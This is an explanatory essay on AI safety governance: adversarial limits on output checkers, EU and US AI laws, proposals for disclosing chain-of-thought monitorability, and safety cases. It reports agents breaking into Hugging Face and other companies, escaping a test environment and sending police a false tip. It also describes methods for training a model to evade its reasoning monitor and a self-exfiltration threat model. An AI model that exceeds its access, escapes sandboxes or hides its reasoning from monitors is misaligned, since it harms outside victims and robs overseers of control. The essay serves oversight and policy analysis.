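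But this reasoning doesn't rule out reducing the risk further, and a reduction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million would matter a great deal. If a risk of 1 in a million is still too high, it makes sense not to build the system. That decision depends on how large the risk is and how much risk people will accept, and an impossibility theorem doesn't establish either one.

Another reply concerns adversaries, who look for the rare cases that an average hides. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound. If an adversary is behind a share α of uses, gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least

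α × σ × λ.

Suppose fraudsters send 1 in 10,000 of the firm's invoices, succeed half the time and take at least £100,000 each time they succeed. The expected loss is then at least £5 per invoice, or £10,000 a month on 2,000 invoices, even if the guard never makes a mistake on a genuine invoice.

Pérez-Acle tested the most extreme kind of adversary by writing a program against each of eight checkers. Only the checker that ran its program for the full time allowed was always right. Each adversarial program has to contain and run a copy of the checker it targets, so keeping the checker secret makes the attack harder. Secrecy may not stop an agent that can try the checker many times. Such an agent need not be malicious. Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for clues about a scorer that they believed would judge them.

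A proof about one system also does not apply to other systems. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that somebody could take a program its developers had proved safe, remove the safety features and distribute copies. No proof about the original would prevent that. Controlling every AI system in the world is therefore a different and much harder problem than controlling one.

### Guarantees and estimates

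Amer and colleagues ask anyone who proposes an AI system or a restriction to distinguish what they have proved, what they have measured and what they only expect. A proved guarantee covers every case within its assumptions, including those an adversary picks, while a measured estimate gives a rate for cases like those in the sample.

| Claim about the payment agent | Support | What could make it fail |
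|---|---|---|
| No transfer passes the lock without a matching entry in the register | Proof about the lock's code | The agent finds another route to the bank, or forges an entry |
| On invoices like last quarter's, the agent will attempt one to four unapproved payments a month | Measurement | New suppliers, a new model or a fraudster |
| The agent will never do anything the firm regrets | Neither | Nobody has defined the property |

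The theorems rule out some guarantees, but they set no minimum for the average error. Suppose 500 standard letters make up 99 per cent of what the agent needs to send, and staff have checked that each is allowed. A guard that allows only those letters blocks every forbidden one and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of what the agent needs to send. Amer and colleagues prove that such a guard exists for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, and that the share of wrongly blocked outputs can be made as small as desired. For an undecidable policy, however, no single procedure can produce all these guards, so people may have to work out which outputs are safe.

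No method can therefore guarantee that every possible AI system is safe, or separate all safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour in advance. But none of the proofs rules out predicting, detecting, explaining or blocking a specified kind of failure in a particular system. Whether a developer can do this depends on the system, the property and the setting, and the developer has to show it by proof or measurement in each case.

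Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require something a program visibly does, because a finite record can then show that it complied. "The agent files a list of intended payments before it makes the first one" is such a rule, unlike the ban on unapproved payments. But an agent can file the list and still pay the wrong supplier, so a rule that an agent can easily be shown to follow may not be the one people most need it to follow.

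## What law, standards and safety cases can require

Lawmakers have the same problem as Pérez-Acle's rule writers. They can require a company to keep records, which an inspector can ask to see, or they can require people to oversee a system effectively, which matters more but is much harder to verify. The European Union's AI Act requires both.

The Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which are mainly those used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and those that serve as safety parts in regulated products such as lifts. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so almost none of these duties would apply to the firm's payment agent. If the firm also used a model to rank job applicants, that system would be high-risk.

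Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products.

### Sorting the duties and checking them

The table shows, for the hiring system, whether an outsider such as a regulator, an auditor or a court could check compliance with each duty without taking the company's word for it.

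| Duty in the AI Act | Main problem | What an outsider can check | What is much harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | Monitorability | Whether a staged event appears in the log | Whether the log will contain what a future investigator needs |
| Information for the firms that use the system (Article 13) | Predictability | Whether the stated accuracy holds on new cases | Whether the list of known risks is complete |
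| Human oversight, including a way to stop the system (Article 14) | Controllability | Whether the system halts when someone tells it to | Whether the overseer would know when to halt it |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Predictability and monitorability | Whether the provider has a plan and collects data | Whether it looks for the right problems |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Explainability | Whether the applicant received one she can read | Whether it is true |

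Some articles address several problems at once. Article 14, for example, requires that overseers can spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system in a safe state. A provider could install an effective stop button and still leave the overseer with no good way to tell that something is wrong.

Logs do well in this test because an inspector can create the evidence herself. She can submit a made-up application, check that it was logged, and check again five months later, since the Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months. But a log can meet the rules and still be of little use. If it records each applicant's score but not the text the model read, it will show that an applicant came last but not that an instruction hidden in a rival's CV caused the low ranking.

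Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. Suppose an employer tells a job applicant that it rejected her because she lacked management experience. She can judge whether this explanation is clear, but only the employer and its vendor can test whether it is true, by adding management experience to her application and running the system again. A regulator could make compliance easier to check by requiring them to run such tests on a sample of explanations and keep the results.

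"Effective" oversight needs similar treatment, because experiments have shown that people often approve a machine's mistakes. Suppose a regulator secretly adds 50 wrongly ranked applications to the reviewers' queue and requires the reviewers to correct at least 40. Reviewers who catch only half of such errors would pass about once in 84,000 attempts. A pass is strong evidence that the reviewers catch more than half of errors like the planted ones, but only if nobody warned them.

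### Rules for the companies that build the models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, and its main duties have applied since August 2025. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models should evaluate their models, report serious incidents, publish a summary of their safety framework where this is needed to manage the risks, and give independent evaluators adequate access, including to chains of thought. Signatories must always assess certain risks, including loss of control. The Code gives transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safety measure, but it doesn't set a minimum level of monitorability.

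California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European duties. In some cases, it also applies to models that the company uses only internally, where the risk comes from models circumventing oversight.

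An outsider can easily check whether a report arrived on time, but not whether the developer reported everything. Reporting duties also depend on monitoring, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents, so a 72-hour deadline starting from that discovery would have expired 12 days after the break-in. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, but when a model deceives only its own developer, there may be no outside victim to disclose it.

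The White House accord of September 2026 has less legal force, because a company that ignores it breaks no law. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and according to the Associated Press and Forbes it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Outsiders can check whether a company has appointed the auditor and the committee, but the auditor has to judge whether the controls work. That judgment will be of little use unless the auditor can see the evidence and publish the findings.

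Congress could replace much of this. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that the company would support state laws until Congress acts. Anthropic had meanwhile circulated a draft federal bill. After it leaked, Wiblin criticised it in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. By his account, the bill would stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which are among the duties that outsiders can check most easily.

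Wiblin also objects to the draft's rules on halting a model's training. The Commerce Secretary would have to persuade a single federal court that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work, and each order would lapse after 45 days. A high bar protects companies from arbitrary orders, but this one would also require the government to predict how and when a model could cause a catastrophe, which is the kind of forecast that current methods handle worst.

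### What standards add

Standards can turn a vague duty into steps that an auditor can follow. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers whether people can observe a system's state, how control passes from the system to a person, what resources that handover takes, and how to test it, among other topics. A firm buying a payment agent could base its contract on these topics, for example by requiring the vendor to show that a clerk can take over within two minutes and that no payments go out in the meantime.

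ISO/IEC 42001, which OpenAI cites as an influence on its framework, covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify that a company assigns responsibility for risks and reviews them regularly, but the certificate doesn't show that anyone can stop a particular model. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for AI safety by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

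### A proposal for disclosing monitorability

None of these laws or standards requires developers to report how monitorable their models are. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose that developers report this with every major release or every quarter. They argue that monitoring through reasoning text depends on a chain of five conditions, and they choose an indicator for each.

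| Condition | How it can fail | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model reasons in its activations instead | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders |
| People can read it | It drifts into compressed or private language | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the actual computation | It justifies an answer already reached, serves only as filler, or hides a code | Scores on several tests of faithfulness |
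| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, colludes with the model or accepts its excuses | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past |
| The text adds something to what the actions show | The text is too poor to help, or monitors of actions catch up | The difference that reading it makes to detection |

Davies and Bearman want several tests for the third condition because each detects a different fault. One test, like Bürger and colleagues', checks whether the text mentions a detail known to influence the answer, which can reveal a justification written after the fact. Another alters the text and checks whether the answer gets worse, which helps to show whether the words matter or only let the model do more computation. A third rewords the text without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording may have carried information that a reader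 would miss.

When several indicators get worse together, monitoring first failed at the earliest condition that no longer holds. For example, if a model stops putting most of its reasoning into text, legibility scores for the little it still writes out are not very important.

The last indicator, called *uplift*, can be negative. It was minus 32 percentage points in the AISI experiment in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of another model's violations. If a developer published only the detection rate measured with the reasoning included, readers would think the violations were hard to detect, when the reasoning text had misled the monitor.

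Davies and Bearman scored 21 candidate indicators from 1 to 5 on five criteria and chose from among them. One criterion was whether a third party could verify the result without trusting the developer. This counted against measures of *why* monitorability falls, such as how strongly training puts pressure on the reasoning text, because outsiders usually can't verify them and developers guard the details of their training. The disclosures would therefore be better at showing that monitorability had fallen than at showing how to restore it. The scores also depend partly on judgement, because the scale defines only 1 and 5.

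Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and rated all three as fully disclosing uplift and only partly disclosing the other four indicators. They conclude that reporting all five indicators is feasible because at least one developer has reported each one. That conclusion holds only if partial reports count, and the companies' methods differ too much to compare the companies reliably.

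Access to the raw reasoning is the most important part of the proposal because outsiders need it to reproduce most of the other scores. Since competitors could train their own models on the reasoning, and it sometimes contains dangerous information, Davies and Bearman would limit access to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside a developer. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR for a pilot assessment, and Google DeepMind says it may grant such access where this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Anthropic would generally seek to share architectural details with evaluators if those details were highly relevant to a risk, but it warns that they could leak.

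The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives another reason not to publish the reasoning itself. If the public could read it, developers would be under pressure to train models to make their reasoning look respectable, which would make it less useful to monitors. Giving evaluators confidential access largely avoids this problem.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, Davies and Bearman let developers choose their own tests. This lets them use the best methods available and leaves no fixed benchmark to train towards, but it also lets a developer choose tests that make its model look better than it is. Second, the proposal doesn't measure whether a monitor covers all the relevant activity. Good scores on all five indicators would not have revealed that OpenAI was hardly monitoring the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a regulator would also need to ask what share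 of its agents a developer monitors.

### Why accountability may need readable reasoning

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. They begin with the incidents of 2026, which involved other companies' systems as well as OpenAI's. Anthropic agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several companies.

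The agent that sent the police a false tip may have believed it, may have mistaken the police for part of a test, or may have known the tip was false. The message could look the same in all three cases, but a developer would need a different remedy for each. A court might also want to know whether the developer could have foreseen the act, and similar reasoning in earlier transcripts would be strong evidence that the developer could have.

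According to the summary in Dog Shirt Daily's *The Show Today is Canceled*, O'Keefe and Winter want companies to agree more formally on a minimum level of monitorability, and to commit to advancing AI capabilities only if monitoring remains intact. They credit the leading companies with trying to preserve readable reasoning, but think more aggressive policies may be necessary because capabilities are advancing fast while monitorability declines.

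There is a strong argument that investigators need to know an agent's reasons, but accountability doesn't always require it. A law could make developers pay for damage their agents cause, whatever the agents were trying to do, as many legal systems do for defective products. The victim would still need records that connect the damage to a particular company's agent. An agent's reasoning text can also misrepresent why it acted, so a court that treated the text as a confession could reach the wrong conclusion.

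Satya Thallam argues that the testing failures at OpenAI and Anthropic happened mainly because people misconfigured the test environments, not because models outsmarted the people running the tests. Dog Shirt Daily's *Today's Show Will Be at 10:30 am Eastern Time* reports that he wants Congress to make incident reports mandatory, so that companies have more reason to invest in security. Such a law would help whether or not models keep reasoning in text, but written reasoning would still help an investigator find out whether a model recognised that it had left the test.

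### The case against constraining design

A legislature could go further and ban architectures that let models reason at length without producing readable text. The objections concern cost, competition and measurement.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models became more monitorable as their chains of thought grew longer, but generating the extra text takes more computing power, time and money. If architectures with hidden reasoning turn out to be much more efficient, banning them would make every user pay for monitorability, including those who only use a model to edit e-mails.

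A rule that bound only some developers could also shift work to developers it didn't cover. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose five criteria for rules made under uncertainty. One is that a rule should impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely. Another is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries. A ban on efficient architectures in one country could easily fail both criteria. A duty to disclose would be less burdensome, but it could still embarrass an honest company more than one that chose easy tests.

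The objection about competition is also an argument for a common rule. Each developer may hesitate to preserve monitorability unless its rivals do too, and publicity alone may not change that. OpenAI received heavy criticism after it reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, but it released the model anyway. A rule that applied to every major developer would remove the competitive advantage of giving up readable reasoning, though without an international agreement it would cover only developers that sell in countries that adopt it.

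The best reason to delay legal requirements is probably that the measures are immature. A law that required monitors to detect 90 per cent of harmful behaviour would mean little while each developer chose its own scenarios, agents and monitors. It could also lock in a method that becomes outdated. The Frontier Model Forum recommends architectures that need written reasoning, but only if all else is equal and only "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight".

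Lawmakers have options between disclosure and a ban. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal by Shah and Dragan under which a developer that moved away from readable reasoning would have to show that monitorability had not declined. Governments could also require monitorable models for their own sensitive work and leave other customers free to choose. Both options require trustworthy measurements, but a measurement error would do less damage than under a general ban.

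### How a safety case combines the four properties

A *safety case* requires a developer to give a structured argument that what it has built is safe enough for a given context, whereas a design rule specifies what to build. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to other safety-critical industries.

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, distinguishes four arguments a developer might make:

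- *Inability:* the system could not cause a catastrophe if it tried.
- *Control:* it might be able to, but the safeguards would prevent it.
- *Trustworthiness:* it could, but there is evidence that it reliably would not.
- *Deference:* another AI system, which people have reason to trust, vouches for it.

The arguments from inability and trustworthiness are forecasts of what a system can do and what it will do, respectively. An explanation of the system's behaviour can support either. The argument from control usually needs both a monitor and a way to block or stop the system.

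Schulz combines an inability argument with a control argument. Suppose the danger is a model copying itself to a computer outside its developer's control. The developer first shows that the model can't do this without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that could lead to such an escape. The reasoning text doesn't have to be completely faithful. The model may pad it with irrelevant steps or solve harmless problems in its activations, as long as it can't plan the escape without the monitor noticing.

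Both parts are hard to test. If a tester blocks the chain of thought, the model may reason in its reply to the user instead, which makes it look more capable without reasoning text than it is. The test can also underrate the model, which may deliberately do badly or use meaningless filler text to gain extra computation. Models can now do more without written reasoning, which weakens this part of the argument because fewer dangerous tasks clearly require it.

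Schulz recommends testing the monitor with an approach by Emmons and colleagues that gives the model increasing help in evading it. Researchers tell the model how the monitor works, give it strategies for hiding its reasoning and private space to plan, and then run an automated search for better strategies. Finally, they train the model against the monitor, and with enough of this training, evasion succeeded completely. Schulz thinks the monitor for a widely used system has to withstand every evasion method that a prompt could contain, since the model may come across research papers that describe them. Nobody knows how to compare the final stage of the test with the pressures of ordinary training.

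A monitor that passed all these tests would cover only dangers that require readable reasoning. If a model could cause a catastrophe without such reasoning, the developer would need a separate argument for that danger.

### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would bring the argument forward from a model's release to its training, when the agents in the July incident were already breaking into other systems. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main guidelines, which cover all four properties:

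- For predictability, developers would track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further work.
- For monitorability, they would keep the reasoning text away from automated graders and run a live monitor that misses very few misaligned actions.
- For explainability, they would store transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can trust them later.
- For controllability, they would have models attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and use an alert that calls a member of staff and automatically pauses the affected run.

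The guidelines do not cover deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Zvi is unsure the proposals would be enough, but thinks they would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full.

Outsiders could check several of these guidelines with the right access. For example, an evaluator could try to edit a stored transcript, or trigger a false alert and time the pause. Judging whether the whole argument justified continuing would be much harder. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may examine the decision. An outsider who sees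 only the decision can confirm that a review took place, but not that the evidence supported the decision.

### When one claim can make up for another

A simple calculation helps to show how the claims in a safety case depend on one another. Suppose an agent attempts *a* harmful acts a year, the monitor misses a share *m* of them, and people fail to stop a share *s* of those it catches. If there is no other safeguard, the number of harmful acts that succeed is

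*a* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*].

Suppose a payment agent has no lock on its bank connection and attempts 24 unapproved payments a year. If the monitor misses 5 per cent and the firm is too slow to stop 10 per cent of those detected, about 3.5 succeed. A perfect monitor would reduce this only to 2.4. With the original monitor, reducing the share of detected payments that the firm fails to stop to 1 per cent would bring the total down to about 1.4. If the firm can't stop payments at all, all 24 succeed, however good the monitor is.

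The value of *a* is a forecast. If it comes from tests that the agent recognised, the real number of attempts might be 240, and about 35 would succeed. Explainability affects how far people should trust the numbers, although it doesn't appear in the formula. If the firm knows that hidden orders cause the breaches, it can tell that a new group of suppliers might raise *a*.

| Weak claim | What can make up for it | When that fails |
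|---|---|---|
| Predictability: nobody knows how often the agent will attempt harm | A restriction that blocks every attempt | Nobody thought to forbid the act |
| Monitorability: the monitor misses many attempts | A restriction, or strong evidence that the agent is unable to do serious harm | The harm is in the content of permitted work, such as bad advice |
| Explainability: nobody knows why the agent behaves as it does | A long record in the same setting, or a restriction | The agent gets a new job, new tools or a new model |
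| Controllability: nobody can stop the agent in time | Strong evidence that it is unable to do serious harm | The only other safeguard is an alarm |

OpenAI makes similar trade-offs as a model moves from training to use. During training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring, and it now keeps frontier training off the live internet. Employees and customers need models that can reach their files and tools, so the company has to loosen those restrictions and rely more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A safety case that was sound in the sandbox can't simply carry over to deployment, because evidence that a model couldn't reach the internet doesn't show what it will do when connected to a customer's bank account.
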